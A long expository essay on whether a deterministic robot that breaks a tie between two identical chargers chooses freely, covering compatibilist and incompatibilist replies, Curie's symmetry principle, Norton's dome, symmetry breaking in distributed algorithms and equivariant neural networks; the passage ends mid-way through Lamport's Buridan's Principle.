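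Determinism makes the puzzle harder. Suppose Jocasta believes that the world obeys certain deterministic laws. Somebody asks her whether it does, and she says yes because she wants to tell the truth. This was clearly the right answer, and we would like to explain why by saying that "no" would have been false. But if the past had been the same and she had said "no", her answer would have broken the laws, so "no" would have been true. We could keep the laws and change the past instead, but then the same problem arises when somebody asks her about a past event. We want to keep both the laws and the past and change only her answer, which is impossible under determinism.

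Schwarz looks for a solution in the design of a robot. Its designer might program it to send current down the red wire whenever raising its left arm would help, but if the arm is against a wall, the same current will make it push the wall instead. A better design gives the robot a set of basic commands to choose from and information about what each is likely to cause in different conditions. Schwarz would leave out information about what causes the commands, because otherwise the robot might choose a command because it preferred the past that went with it.

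The robot between the chargers could make this mistake. Suppose it has usually gone left on days when a technician had just serviced its battery. If it reasoned backwards from its options to their causes, it might go left in order to have a recently serviced battery. This would break the tie for a worthless reason, since going left has no effect on whether the technician came. An engineer can prevent the mistake by having the robot treat "left" and "right" as things that just happen when it chooses them. Its database would then contain nothing about where the choice came from, so the robot would not be representing the choice as random.

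Designers therefore have a good practical reason to build a deterministic machine that treats its options as uncaused. Schwarz suspects that evolution built people in roughly the same way. But he thinks this picture of uncaused options is a fiction for both people and robots, though we may have to keep using it because a physically accurate replacement would be too hard to work with. His account supports the claim that the robot represents both turns as open, but it also gives us reason not to infer that they were open.

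### The objection that only one turn was possible

An incompatibilist will say that a useful fiction is not enough for freedom. The robot had no control over the laws of nature or how its engineer had built it, and these, together with the position of the chargers, fixed its left turn. It could never have gone right, however many times the program marked that turn as open. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version of this argument as it applies to people. He argued that if nobody can do anything that would make the laws or the distant past different, then people in a deterministic world can make only the choices they do make. Schwarz points out that redefining freedom does not solve this problem, because the question is whether anyone ever has more than one option.

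*Fisher's Argument*, a page of philosophy notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, describes how a critic named Fisher used incompatibilism against two researchers, Boden and Sloman. They had hoped that programs able to plan and pursue purposes would show how free action fits into a scientific view of the world. Fisher accepted that much of what they expected from AI might come about, but thought none of it would show this. He argued that if a machine could act freely, so could a human. But he held that determinism is true and that no human can act freely if it is, so he concluded that no machine can act freely either.

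Fisher's argument depends on a disputed claim about the whole universe. An incompatibilist can deny that the robot is free without making that claim. But they cannot then conclude that people are unfree, so they must explain what about human brains gives people more than one possible action.

Compatibilists have several replies. McCarthy observed that "can" has a series of increasingly narrow meanings. A man can run at top speed for an hour if we consider only how his joints could move, but not once we take his muscles into account. In the narrowest sense, people can do only what they actually do, and McCarthy thought this sense superfluous because "does" already covers it. He also distinguished freedom that comes from physics from the freedom that matters in practice. He wrote that East Germany deprived its citizens of choices, not of whatever freedom quantum mechanics might provide.

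List agrees that free will requires real alternatives, but he thinks a system's alternatives depend on the level at which we describe it. If we describe a computer by the state of every logic gate, only one next step is possible. If we describe it by its beliefs and goals, the same description may fit many gate states, which may lead to different actions. At that level the system can have alternatives even though its hardware is deterministic.

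The tie is a clear example. Suppose two robots have low batteries and each scores its two chargers equally, but one has the left-hand charger first in its list and the other has the right-hand one first. The same description of goals and scores fits both robots, yet they turn in opposite directions, so the description leaves both turns possible. It would not if the scores were 41 and 40. But the tie also shows a weakness in this reply. List requires that an agent's goals and beliefs control its actions, and both turns are possible at the level of the robot's goals because those goals do not control which way it turns.

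Hadley's *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon* describes a deterministic agent that could do otherwise in a more practical sense. Hadley gives the agent an additional goal, "independence", which it satisfies by responding to challenges. If it always signs its name with its right hand and somebody challenges it to do otherwise, this goal outweighs habit and it signs with its left. Hadley would test for free will by looking for rare actions like this that have no apparent value to the agent, because ordinary variation in behavior does not prove free will.

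The charging robot could have such a goal, earning one point for meeting a challenge. If a bystander then said "I bet you can't go right", the right-hand charger's score would rise to 41 and the robot would go there. But the challenge removes the tie, so it shows only that the robot turns right in different circumstances. Incompatibilists want to know whether it could have turned right in exactly the same circumstances. Hadley replies that people who say they could have done otherwise have never meant anything so exact. They mean that they might have acted differently on another day, in another mood, or if someone had prompted them.

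Hadley may be right about what most people mean, but that doesn't refute an incompatibilist who thinks freedom requires more. Part of the disagreement is over what "free will" means. The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum, whom List quotes, define free will as "the ability to violate physics" and conclude that no deterministic entity has it. But they define the exercise of free will as choosing between two or more options, which they think a suitable machine can do. The Blums and McCarthy could agree about everything that happens inside the robot and still disagree about whether it has free will.

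### The objection that the engineer chose

Another objection is that the engineer who wrote the program, not the machine, chose the left-hand charger. This idea goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computing machine in the 1840s. *Some more objections*, a lecture from the University of St Andrews, summarises her objection as the view that computers do what we know how to order them to do, and so nothing really new.

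The American philosopher Susan Wolf imagined an android that looks and acts just like a person, while a programmer controls its every thought and movement from moment to moment. She concluded that it would make no sense to resent the android or feel grateful to it. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency*, from the same university as the notes on Fisher, replies that such an android is a remotely operated vehicle, so anger at it makes sense as anger at the operator. The charging robot is different because nobody is steering it when it turns left.

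According to the same page, an ordinary programmed machine is no better off. A paranoid man called Ted rigs up a gun with strings and pulleys so that it fires at anyone who opens his door. If it kills the postman, we should lock up Ted. Ted then builds an armed robot that recognises faces, shoots strangers, and learns to spare anybody he talks to in a normal tone. It kills a substitute postman. We would scrap the robot to prevent more deaths, but Ted still belongs in a secure hospital. The page's conclusion is that no machine can be an agent, because an agent must have agency of its own, and every machine is designed and programmed and so has only agency derived from its designer.

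Ted's robot is good evidence about blame, but McCarthy had already set blame aside as something that needs more than simple free will. The general argument depends on whether a designed thing can have any agency of its own. According to *Machine Intentions*, the case against this rests on the idea that machines get their intentions from their designers' ambitions. That is plausible for the robot's aim of keeping its battery charged, which the engineer wanted, but much less plausible for the left turn. The engineer may never have thought about ties, and may have listed the left-hand charger first only because an electrician installed it first. If nobody wanted the robot to go left, it cannot have got an intention to go left from anyone.

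According to *Turing and Free Will*, Alan Turing said that if a program led to "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* answers that a surprising design is still a design, and that any praise for the surprise should go to the designer. It also traces the agency of machines that learn through reward and punishment to whoever gives out the rewards. This reasoning goes too far, because it would also trace children's agency to the parents who reward and punish them. The robot's left turn may well have been unanticipated, but it was hardly interesting. An engineer's failure to think about ties shows that the engineer did not choose left, but not that the robot did.

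#### A person made to order

The objection assumes that having a designer makes an agent unfree. The philosopher Alfred Mele tested a similar assumption with a thought experiment about a human being. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She creates a zygote, a fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie grows up mentally healthy, self-controlled and good at deliberating. The first premise of Mele's argument, quoted in Fischer's *Zygote Argument Remixed*, is that the way Diana produced the zygote makes Ernie neither free nor morally responsible. The second is that Ernie is relevantly similar to anyone else in a deterministic universe, and the conclusion is that nobody there is free.

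Compatibilists disagree about why this argument fails. *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* defends a "hard-line" reply to such arguments, in which the compatibilist refuses to grant that the manipulated person is unfree. Schlosser, in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, instead rejects the claim that Ernie is relevantly like everyone else. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, distinguishes four ways of understanding the argument and finds that none of them threatens compatibilism.

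If the right reply is that Ernie is free in spite of Diana, then having a designer does not by itself make the robot unfree. If the right reply is that ordinary people differ from Ernie in some way that matters, the robot might be unfree because of its design while people remain free in a deterministic world. Diana planned Ernie's act thirty years ahead, but nobody planned the robot's left turn. On the other hand, Ernie has a healthy adult's powers of deliberation and the robot has only a list and a scoring rule, so even a philosopher who is sure that Ernie acts freely could doubt that the robot does.

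The claim that nothing outside the robot dictates its turn is therefore ambiguous. It may mean only that nobody is giving the robot instructions when it turns, which is true, but also true of a music box as it plays. If it means that nothing outside the robot has ever shaped what it does, the claim is false, as it would be for any person, since parents shape what their children do.

### Whether a person does anything more

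The reconstructed argument also needs the claim that a person who freely picks does nothing that the robot doesn't do. Stone's account of picking supports this claim, because it says that people also fall back on a process unrelated to reasons. Decision theory requires no more than this either. *Why Be Random?* notes that, under decision theory, any way of choosing between equally attractive options is acceptable, whether random or not. By that standard, always taking the first item on a list is as good as any method a person might use.

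Leibniz and al-Ghazali would both have rejected the claim. Leibniz denied that people ever choose between equal alternatives, so he would have seen no free human choice for the robot's turn to resemble. Al-Ghazali thought people have a special will for making such choices. The robot lacks this will and still reaches a charger, so the will is not needed to break a tie, although al-Ghazali could answer that it is needed to break one freely.

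McCarthy thought that people do more than simple machines when they choose. He described a typical chess program as scoring each move in turn and comparing only the scores. A human player compares the consequences in detail and also considers the available moves as a whole, for example by noticing that a position is cramped because it has few good moves. People also act to give themselves more choices. One of McCarthy's examples is someone who drives to work instead of cycling so that they can shop on the way home.

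If freedom requires this kind of awareness, the robot is not free, and a shopper who takes a can without thinking may not be choosing freely either. McCarthy saw this awareness as something for engineers to build, because he expected useful robots to need it. A better robot could notice that it had two chargers to choose from and prefer rooms with two to rooms with one, in case one broke. It would still go left if the chargers had equal scores and the list was the same.

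## The argument that a perfectly symmetrical machine cannot choose

In every version so far, the robot has had something that favoured one side when its chargers tied, such as the order of its list or a default in its code. Suppose an engineer removes every such bias. The new robot subtracts the left charger's score from the right charger's and steers right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. If the right charger scores 41 and the left 40, the robot goes right, as it should. If both score 40, the result is zero, and the robot drives straight ahead between the chargers until its battery runs out.

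If the robot and the room are perfectly symmetrical, no deterministic program, however clever, can favour neither side and still pick one. This is a special case of a principle that the French physicist Pierre Curie published in 1894.

### Curie's principle

Curie was working on crystals. A crystal's properties depend on how its atoms are arranged, so they must have at least the symmetries of that arrangement. If an electric field acts on the crystal, only the symmetries that the crystal and the field share need survive. Curie stated the general rule that an effect has at least the symmetries of its causes. So if an effect is lopsided, something in its causes was lopsided too. An effect can be more symmetrical than its causes, as when a robot ignores a lopsided room and stands still.

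The idea that an effect must share the symmetries of its cause looks like a direct application of Leibniz's principle of sufficient reason, but philosophers disagree about whether it is true. The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Curie's Truism* (2016) that it is true only as a tautology. In his restatement, if a cause has a symmetry, and the rule that leads from cause to effect respects that symmetry, then the effect has it too. Whether this applies to a given case depends on what we call the cause and the rule.

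Norton's example is a ball thrown horizontally. If the cause is just the ball and its velocity, we can rotate the cause about the line of the throw without changing it, but rotating the effect changes it because the ball's path curves downwards. Curie's principle fails here because the law of falling bodies makes down a special direction. A physicist can save the principle by counting the earth's gravitational field as part of the cause, which then also has a special direction. Norton denies that this is always possible, since a law of nature could itself have a preferred direction. The laws of the weak nuclear force, for example, are different for left-handed and right-handed particles. Roberts (2016), in *Curie's hazard*, argues that Curie's principle works for Curie's own electrical example but fails in many others, and that this failure allowed physicists to discover the handedness of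 nature by experiment.

Chance causes a different problem. A heavy atom that is the same in every direction can decay by emitting a particle in one direction. The effect is less symmetrical than its cause if we take it to be the particle's flight, but perfectly symmetrical if we take it to be the set of probabilities for all the directions, since every direction is equally likely. Norton thinks that both descriptions are legitimate and that we choose between them only according to our purposes or whims. Even Jenann Ismael, who defends the principle in *Curie's Principle* (1997), warns that its content depends on what "cause" and "effect" mean.

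### The proof for a robot between two chargers

We can avoid this dispute by stating the conditions for the robot exactly. Let s be the whole situation, including the robot's internal state and everything that reaches its sensors, and let F(s) be what the robot does in it. Let M swap left and right, so that it turns "go left" into "go right". The proof assumes that the robot's rule treats mirrored situations in mirrored ways, so that F(M(s)) = M(F(s)) in every situation. It also assumes that the actual situation is its own mirror image, so that M(s) = s.

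```
F(s) = F(M(s))       because the situation is its own mirror image
F(M(s)) = M(F(s))    because the rule treats mirrored situations in mirrored ways
F(s) = M(F(s))       so the action is its own mirror image
```

The robot can't go left or right, because neither action is its own mirror image. It can stand still, reverse, or drive straight ahead. Waiting won't help, because the same reasoning applies to every later state for as long as the room stays symmetrical. A more intelligent program wouldn't help either, because the proof doesn't depend on the program being simple.

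The proof assumes determinism, because it treats F(s) as a single action. A robot that tossed a truly random coin could go left or right in the same situation. Symmetry would then require only that left and right be equally likely, as with the directions of the decaying atom.

The proof also implies that if a deterministic machine settles a tie, its rule, state or input must be asymmetric. The line "when scores are equal, go left" is an asymmetry in the rule. A stored list with the left-hand charger first is an asymmetry in the state, and a window on one side of the robot's camera view is an asymmetry in the input. Norton's criticism is relevant here because we have some freedom in how we sort these cases. A physicist would probably count the whole program as part of the robot's state, since it is a pattern of electric charges in a memory chip, and would say that the only rules are the laws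 of physics. The asymmetry in the program would then belong to the state instead of the rule, but it would still exist.

The weak force complicates the proof, because it has a preferred handedness and so the laws of physics are not perfectly mirror-symmetric. An engineer could use a half-turn instead of a mirror. The robot's back would have to look and work exactly like its front, and a half-turn about the room's centre would have to leave the room unchanged. The half-turn swaps the two chargers, and the weak force has no preferred direction, so the three lines of the proof still hold. This robot could only stay where it was or spin on the spot. It couldn't drive forwards, because a half-turn would make that driving backwards.

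The proof doesn't cover ties between chargers that differ. If one is nearer and the other faster, a program can break the tie without favouring left or right, for example by always taking the nearer of two chargers with the same score.

### Abraham's argument against determinism

The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, in *Paradox and Anti-Paradox*, uses the symmetry proof to argue that people are not machines. He imagines a hungry person standing between two identical tables of food, with a body and surroundings that are perfectly symmetrical. His argument, which he also makes in his book *The Science of Freedom*, has four steps:

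1. If a person is a purely physical thing, everything they do follows from physical laws, which are deterministic at the scale of human bodies and treat left and right alike.
2. Such a person, in perfect symmetry, could only stay put or move straight ahead, and would starve.
3. A real person in that situation would go to one of the tables and eat.
4. Therefore a person is not a purely physical thing.

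Abraham thinks that a donkey in the same position would starve, since he assumes, as Descartes did, that animals act only from physical causes. He asks determinists whether they believe a person would starve too, without claiming to prove that the person would eat. In his view, a determinist can consistently say yes, but anyone who thinks the person would eat is already a libertarian or a dualist (someone who holds that the mind is more than the body). Abraham suspects that many determinists have never noticed that their view implies the person would starve.

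#### Defaults and coins

Abraham's readers have tried to find a way for the physical person to reach the food. One of them asked, in an exchange Abraham published as *Buridan’s Man/Donkey*, why a person couldn't have a default for ties, as a computer can, such as taking whichever option comes to mind first. Abraham answered that if "right" comes to mind first, something has already broken the symmetry, and the determinist still has to say what. This is correct and follows from the proof. The reader then asked whether a determinist could say that people aren't symmetrical, and so would reach a table. Abraham agreed. He said that if a creature isn't symmetrical, its asymmetry will determine where it goes, but he wouldn't call that choosing.

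Other readers suggested tossing a coin. Abraham replied that a coin could send a purely physical person left only if the coin, the person or the surroundings were asymmetrical. When a reader asked whether a coin in a perfectly symmetrical world would always land on its edge, he said it would. Another reader proposed that the person spin round until he fell over to one side. Abraham pointed out that spinning already has a direction, and that a perfectly symmetrical body would never lose its balance.

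Abraham does think that a free person could draw lots, but this causes problems for him too. In *Buridan's Donkey, Determinism, and Evolution*, a reader raises the same problem as Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, that someone tossing a coin must choose what heads stands for, and Abraham accepts the point. He suggests handing the decision to somebody else, then notes that if the whole world is symmetrical, the other person may be stuck as well. His most elaborate proposal is for someone who insists on a reason for every step. This person builds a random generator, connects it to a motor and straps himself in, so that the machine carries him to a table without his deciding to go there. A reader asks why the person should wire the motor to follow the generator rather than do the opposite, and Abraham admits that this needs more thought.

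#### The ball on the hilltop

Physicists speak of spontaneous symmetry breaking when symmetrical laws lead to an asymmetrical result. The usual example is a ball balanced on top of a round hill, which eventually rolls down one side. A reader raised this as an objection, and Abraham replied in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* that symmetry breaking requires a special state and some kind of disturbance. On a real hill, a puff of wind is enough. If everything were completely symmetrical, there would be no such wind, and he thinks the ball would stay on top forever.

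Norton has a counterexample to this last claim. He describes a dome whose surface drops by (2/3g)r^(3/2) at a distance r from the top, measured along the surface, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a small object sliding on this dome without friction, Newton's laws reduce to the equation r″ = √r, which means that its acceleration at any moment is the square root of its distance from the top. An object that stays at the top for ever satisfies this equation, because its distance and acceleration are both zero. But so does an object that rests there until some time T and then slides off according to

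```
r = (t − T)⁴ / 144
```

The object's acceleration is then (t − T)²/12, which equals the square root of r. Newton's laws allow the slide to start at any time T and go in any direction, and they give no probabilities for either. The object can therefore leave the top without any push. So even in Newtonian physics, a physical object in perfect symmetry is not always stuck. This does not refute the symmetry proof, because the object's future is not determined. Real domes are made of atoms, so nobody could build one with exactly this shape.

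### Would the symmetrical person really eat?

A determinist can deny that the person would eat. A reader called Uriel made this reply to Abraham, arguing that a determinist shouldn't mind a bizarre result in such a bizarre situation. Spinoza said something similar about his man between food and drink. Another reader, Neil Jordan, objected that our sense of what people would do comes from real people, who evolved in an asymmetrical world, so we can't rely on it when we imagine someone with every asymmetry removed.

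Jordan's objection is strong, because the symmetrical person would be far stranger than he sounds. Suppose someone standing directly in front of him asks him to raise his left hand. The words reach both his ears at the same moment, and the two halves of his brain are mirror images. If he is a purely physical, deterministic creature, the proof applies to this request too, so he can raise both hands or neither, but never just the left. He could not even learn which hand was which. Most people who feel sure that he would walk to a table are probably imagining an ordinary hungry man, who can tell left from right.

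In *Buridan's Ass and Determinism*, a reader points out that a man who was taught as a child to go right when in doubt would do so here. The reader concludes that we have to imagine someone who has lived a completely symmetrical life, and that it is then easier to believe he would starve. Abraham replies that the man's past doesn't matter as long as his body and brain are symmetrical now. That is true, but such a man can't remember being taught to go right unless an equally strong memory of being taught to go left balances it.

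Abraham can say that he only wanted determinists to see what their view implies. That is a fair aim, and the implication is real. But a determinist can conclude that the symmetrical person would starve without weakening the case for determinism, since no one has ever met such a person.

### Does free will explain why he went left?

Even if the person would eat, it is unclear how free will would help him do it. One of Abraham's readers asked why a free will wouldn't also need a reason for taking one side rather than the other. Abraham answered that the will can hold its own lottery, and that this is picking rather than choosing. According to *Buridan’s Donkey Draws Lots*, if asked afterwards why he took that table, the man would say he chose arbitrarily because he had to choose one. Like the robot's scores, his answer explains why he went to one of the two tables, but not why he went to the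 left one.

A reader called Tirgitz thought that even a free person would starve, because two equal things give the mind no basis for choosing. Free will would no more get him to a table than out of a deep pit. Abraham found this hard to believe. Other readers argued in *Buridan's Man* that drawing lots leaves the tables symmetrical but replaces the equal choice between them with an unequal one, between drawing lots and dying, which a deterministic creature could also make. Abraham answered that a deterministic creature has no lots to draw, since nothing in its world is random. He is right, but then the person escapes because of the randomness, and a machine could have the same reason for using it.

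A libertarian may reply that nothing needs to explain why the man went left, because a free act can go one way when it might have gone the other. But a physicalist who believes in chance can say the same. A particle leaving a symmetrical atom flies off in one direction, and nobody concludes from this that the atom has a will. Abraham answers that this kind of chance plays no part at the scale of human bodies. If so, physical people are deterministic, and they would starve for that reason.

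The symmetry proof does not assume that the chooser is made of matter, so a soul that followed fixed rules and had no bias towards either side would be just as stuck as a robot. If Abraham's third step is true, it counts against determinism, but it doesn't support dualism or show that the symmetry is broken by a will rather than by chance. Whether chance could make the choice free is a separate question.

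### Symmetry in real machines

Leibniz denied that a perfectly symmetrical choice could arise. The Philosophy Now article on Buridan's ass suggests that the donkey starves only because we imagine it outside time, whereas a real donkey's situation changes from one moment to the next. That is true of real donkeys, but in a perfectly symmetrical deterministic world the donkey's situation would change only in symmetrical ways, so it would still starve.

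Abraham accepts that perfect symmetry never occurs in practice, and calls real-life nudges a practical solution to a theoretical problem. But together with his remark about creatures that aren't symmetrical, this means his argument doesn't apply to any actual person. Everybody's heart and brain differ from left to right, so the symmetry proof gives no reason to think that a real person who walks to the left-hand table has gone beyond the laws of physics.

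The proof is still useful in computing. Nobody can build two perfectly identical bodies, but programmers make identical copies of a program every day, and the copies can get stuck in the way the proof predicts. Suppose two identical robots arrive at a single charger, and each is programmed to wait if the other is waiting and to back off if the other moves forward. If they run in step, they will wait together or back off together forever. Computer scientists have known since around 1980 that some problems of this sort have no deterministic solution.

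#### Electing a leader

In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied a ring of identical processors that must elect a leader by passing messages to their neighbours. The processors all run the same program and have no names or numbers. She proved that no deterministic program can guarantee a single leader on such a ring. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, summarise her argument for a ring of four. Processors on opposite sides of the ring can always be in the same state. If one decides that it is the leader, the one opposite does so at the same moment, so the election either produces two leaders or never finishes.

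The proof is the same as for the robot, except that it uses a half-turn of the ring instead of swapping left and right. James Aspnes points out in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) that if every processor has its own number, the program can make the one with the highest number the leader. The numbers break the symmetry between the processors, as the order of the list did for the robot.

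Itai and Rodeh use random numbers instead. In each round, every active processor becomes a candidate with probability 1/a, where a is the number of active processors. Each candidate sends a token round the ring, so all the processors can count the candidates. A single candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay active for the next round, and if there are none, the same processors try again. With two processors, exactly one becomes a candidate half the time, so the election takes two rounds on average. For very large rings, the average is still only about 2.44 rounds.

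However, the processors can't be sure of finishing by any particular time. Aspnes explains that if a random program always produced one leader within, say, 100 steps, a programmer could replace its coin flips with a fixed list of results, the same for every processor. The program would then be deterministic and still elect a leader, which Angluin had proved impossible.

#### The dining philosophers

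Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved a similar result about a puzzle invented by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. Some philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A hungry philosopher needs the chopsticks on both sides of her but can pick up only one at a time. The philosophers stand for programs that have to share resources, such as files or printers. Lehmann and Rabin required them all to follow the same instructions and start in the same state. There was no central controller, and the philosophers could communicate only by marking what they shared.

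Under these conditions, no deterministic instructions can guarantee that anybody ever eats. The proof uses a worst-case schedule in which the philosophers repeatedly take turns around the table, one small step each. If their states all match at the start of a round, they still match at the end. If one of them were eating, they would all be eating, which is impossible because neighbours share a chopstick. In the simplest case, every philosopher picks up the chopstick on her left and then waits forever for the one on her right. Telling them to put it down and try again doesn't help, because they all put it down and then all pick it up again.

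Lehmann and Rabin had each hungry philosopher choose left or right at random. She waits for the chopstick on that side, picks it up, and looks for the other. If the other is free, she takes it and eats; otherwise she puts the first down and chooses at random again. They proved that the probability of everyone getting stuck is zero, even if the scheduler knows the result of every random choice made so far. A hostile scheduler could still starve all the philosophers but one, so they also gave a more courteous version, in which a philosopher lets a hungry neighbour go first if she ate more recently than the neighbour did. With that rule, every hungry philosopher eventually eats with probability one.

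They called these random choices "free choice", but the proofs rely only on the choices being random and independent of one another. A small asymmetry would have worked as well. If one philosopher always reached for the right-hand chopstick first while the rest reached for the left, they could never all get stuck, even without random choices.

#### Neural networks that respect a symmetry

The same limit affects a type of neural network that scientists use to study molecules and materials. A rotated molecule is still the same molecule, so researchers build networks in which rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. This property, called equivariance, extends the proof's assumption that F(M(s)) = M(F(s)) from mirrors to rotations and other symmetries. *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks* (2020) proves that equivariant networks obey Curie's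 principle. For example, a network trained to deform a square into a rectangle cannot do it without extra information about which way the rectangle should be longer.

*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) gives an example much like the robot's problem. The formula U(x) = (x² − 1)² describes a landscape with two equally deep valleys, at x = 1 and x = −1, and a hill between them at x = 0. A network that respects the landscape's mirror symmetry can't output either 1 or −1 as the lowest point. It outputs their average, 0, the top of the hill. The robot that steered by the difference between its scores failed in the same way when it drove straight between its chargers.

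Engineers face this problem with real structures. In *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems*, Hendriks, Rokoš and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 upright beams under increasing pressure from above. At a certain point, such a beam buckles left or right with equal probability. A deterministic network trained on examples of both tends to predict their average, a shape that no buckled beam has. The researchers' network, which starts from random noise, accurately predicted both shapes. They also had to disturb the simulated beams slightly, because the equations would otherwise have left them straight.

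Xie and Smidt explain that a network cannot learn a bias of its own when both answers are equally common in the training data, because the data then favour neither side. They instead give the network an extra input chosen at random from a symmetrical set. For the two valleys, this could be an arrow that points left or right. Each arrow leads to one answer, and the two answers together are as symmetrical as the landscape. In *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025) do something similar by requiring only the probabilities of the answers to be symmetrical. Norton used the same idea to reconcile Curie's principle with the decaying atom.

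An equivariant network can also create a tie where none exists. Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026) show in *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* that the network's internal description of an object may be more symmetrical than the object. For three points evenly spaced around a centre, some kinds of description are the same whether the triangle points left or right. A robot whose network was limited to such descriptions could not use a triangular sign to choose between left and right, even though the sign was clear.

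Another remedy is to label each part of the input with its position, as *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) proposes. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, commonly do this with the words of a text, so two identical options in a prompt get different labels.

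## How small differences settle a tie, and how long it takes

The symmetry proof applies only to a robot with no bias towards either side, and every real robot has some bias, if only from a speck of dust on one wheel. If the steering amplifies small drifts, the dust will send the robot to one side. But if the steering corrects small drifts, it will cancel the effect of the dust, and the robot will keep driving straight between the chargers.

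### Unstable balance

A simple equation describes steering that exaggerates drifts:

```
dx/dt = x − x³
```

The value of x is 0 when the robot is heading exactly between the chargers, 1 when it has fully turned to the right-hand one, and −1 for the left-hand one. The left side of the equation, dx/dt, is the rate at which x changes. When x is small, x³ is much smaller, so x grows at a rate almost equal to its own size. A robot that leans slightly to the right soon leans further, which makes it turn faster. The growth stops at 1, where x and x³ are equal.

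The rate is also zero at x = 0. The equation is symmetric between left and right, so a robot that starts at exactly 0 stays there forever, as the symmetry proof requires. But the slightest lean to either side ends this balance, just as the slightest push sends a ball rolling off the top of a hill.

| Starting value of x | Time until x reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | never |
| 0.001 | 6.4 |
| 0.000001 | 13.3 |
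| 0.000000000001 (10⁻¹²) | 27.1 |

The start at 10⁻¹² is a billion times closer to balance than the start at 0.001, but it takes only about four times as long. To see why, rearrange the equation as dt = dx/(x − x³) and add up the time that the robot spends at each value between its start, x₀, and its finish, x₁. The total is

```
t = ln(x₁/x₀) + ½ ln((1 − x₀²)/(1 − x₁²))
```

When x₀ is small and x₁ is 0.5, this is very nearly

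```
t = ln(1/x₀) − 0.55
```

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Multiplying a number by 1,000 adds 6.9 to its logarithm, so a robot that starts a thousand times closer to balance needs only 6.9 more units of time. If one unit is a second, a robot that starts at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a lean far too small for any engineer to measure, still reaches 0.5 in under four minutes.

So a difference too small for anyone to detect can settle a tie quickly. But under the formula, the robot can take any length of time, however long, if it starts close enough to 0.

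### What "spontaneous" means

Physicists would call the robot's turn spontaneous symmetry breaking, and "spontaneous" suggests that the robot turned by itself. Borsboom (2024), in *Spontaneity in Nature and its Relation to Randomness and Indeterminism*, traces the word to the Latin *sponte sua*, "of one's own accord", and thinks it means "without external stimulus" when applied to nature.

The equation justifies only part of this. Nothing outside the robot has to push it all the way to a charger, because its own steering takes it nearly all the way. But x never changes sign, so every robot that reaches the right-hand charger was already leaning right when it started. The steering increases a lean that already exists but doesn't create one. If robots start with a slight lean to the left as often as to the right, half of them will go each way, so the totals will be symmetric even though each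 robot's path is not.

### The disputed case of Norton's dome

The object on Norton's dome seems to be spontaneous in the stronger sense, because under Newton's laws it can leave the top at any time and in any direction without any initial lean.

Very close to the balance point, the push is much stronger on the dome than in the robot's steering. A robot with a lean of a millionth turns at a rate of about a millionth. On the dome, the object's acceleration is the square root of its distance from the top, so a millionth of a unit away it accelerates at a thousandth, which is a thousand times the distance. This ratio grows without limit as the distance shrinks. The Lipschitz condition rules out such behaviour by limiting how sharply a force can change from one place to the next. When the condition holds, each starting state has only one future. In *The Dome*, Norton (2008) explains that he began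 with a textbook example that violates the condition and worked backwards to a physical object that would behave that way.

As a result, leaving the top takes only a finite time. Once the object starts to slide, it is half a unit away after about 2.9 units of time, whereas a robot at x = 0 would never get that far. *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems* (2020) describes a family of such hills, which the philosopher David Malament devised by generalising Norton's dome.

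One objection is that something must start the object moving. Norton replies that its acceleration is still zero at the last moment of rest, so Newton's first law holds, and that there is no first moment of acceleration at which a cause could act. The laws do not require a first cause. Other critics want to add a fourth law that would forbid such cases. Norton answers that physicists worked with three laws for most of the theory's history, and that the additions he has seen would either ban harmless systems or serve only to exclude the awkward ones.

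Norton doesn't expect anyone to see this happen, because quantum mechanics forbids placing an object exactly at the top and exactly at rest. He offers the dome as a discovery about Newton's theory, not about the world. Malament was not sure that either slogan, "Newtonian mechanics is indeterministic" or "the dome is not Newtonian", does justice to the case, according to a passage quoted in *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena. A Critical Study of Physical Interpretations* (2020). The dispute depends partly on what determinism is a claim about. Van Strien points out in *The Norton Dome and the Nineteenth Century Foundations of Determinism* (2014) that philosophers today usually treat it as a property of the equations. Nineteenth-century physicists mainly took it for granted before they wrote any equations down, so a case like the dome need not have troubled them.

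The dome is even less help to anything as large as a robot. Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, replaced Norton's point-sized object with a solid ball and proved that the ball, however small, stays at the top for ever if it starts there at rest. The dome curves infinitely sharply at its top, but the ball's centre stays one radius from the surface and so follows a rounded path. Near the top, the centre therefore moves as it would on an ordinary round hill, and the time the ball needs to escape grows logarithmically without limit as its starting point approaches the top. The balance is still unstable, so the slightest push will move the ball off the top. Chen and Kuo extended the result to some other shapes, and to some bodies that can bend, provided they contain no stored energy to release.

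### Buridan's Principle

In *Buridan's Principle*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2012) argued that no device can be guaranteed to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input that varies continuously. A decision is discrete if its outcomes are separate, like "left" and "right", with nothing acceptable in between. An input varies continuously if it can take any value in a range, as a distance can.

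His proof is about an ass between two bales of hay, but it also applies to the robot. One charger is at position 0 on a line and the other is at position 1. The robot starts at position s on the line, and A(s) is its position after an hour.

1. If the robot starts at a charger, it stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1.
2. The robot obeys the laws of physics, and these are continuous. A small enough change in where it starts makes only a small change in where it is an hour later.
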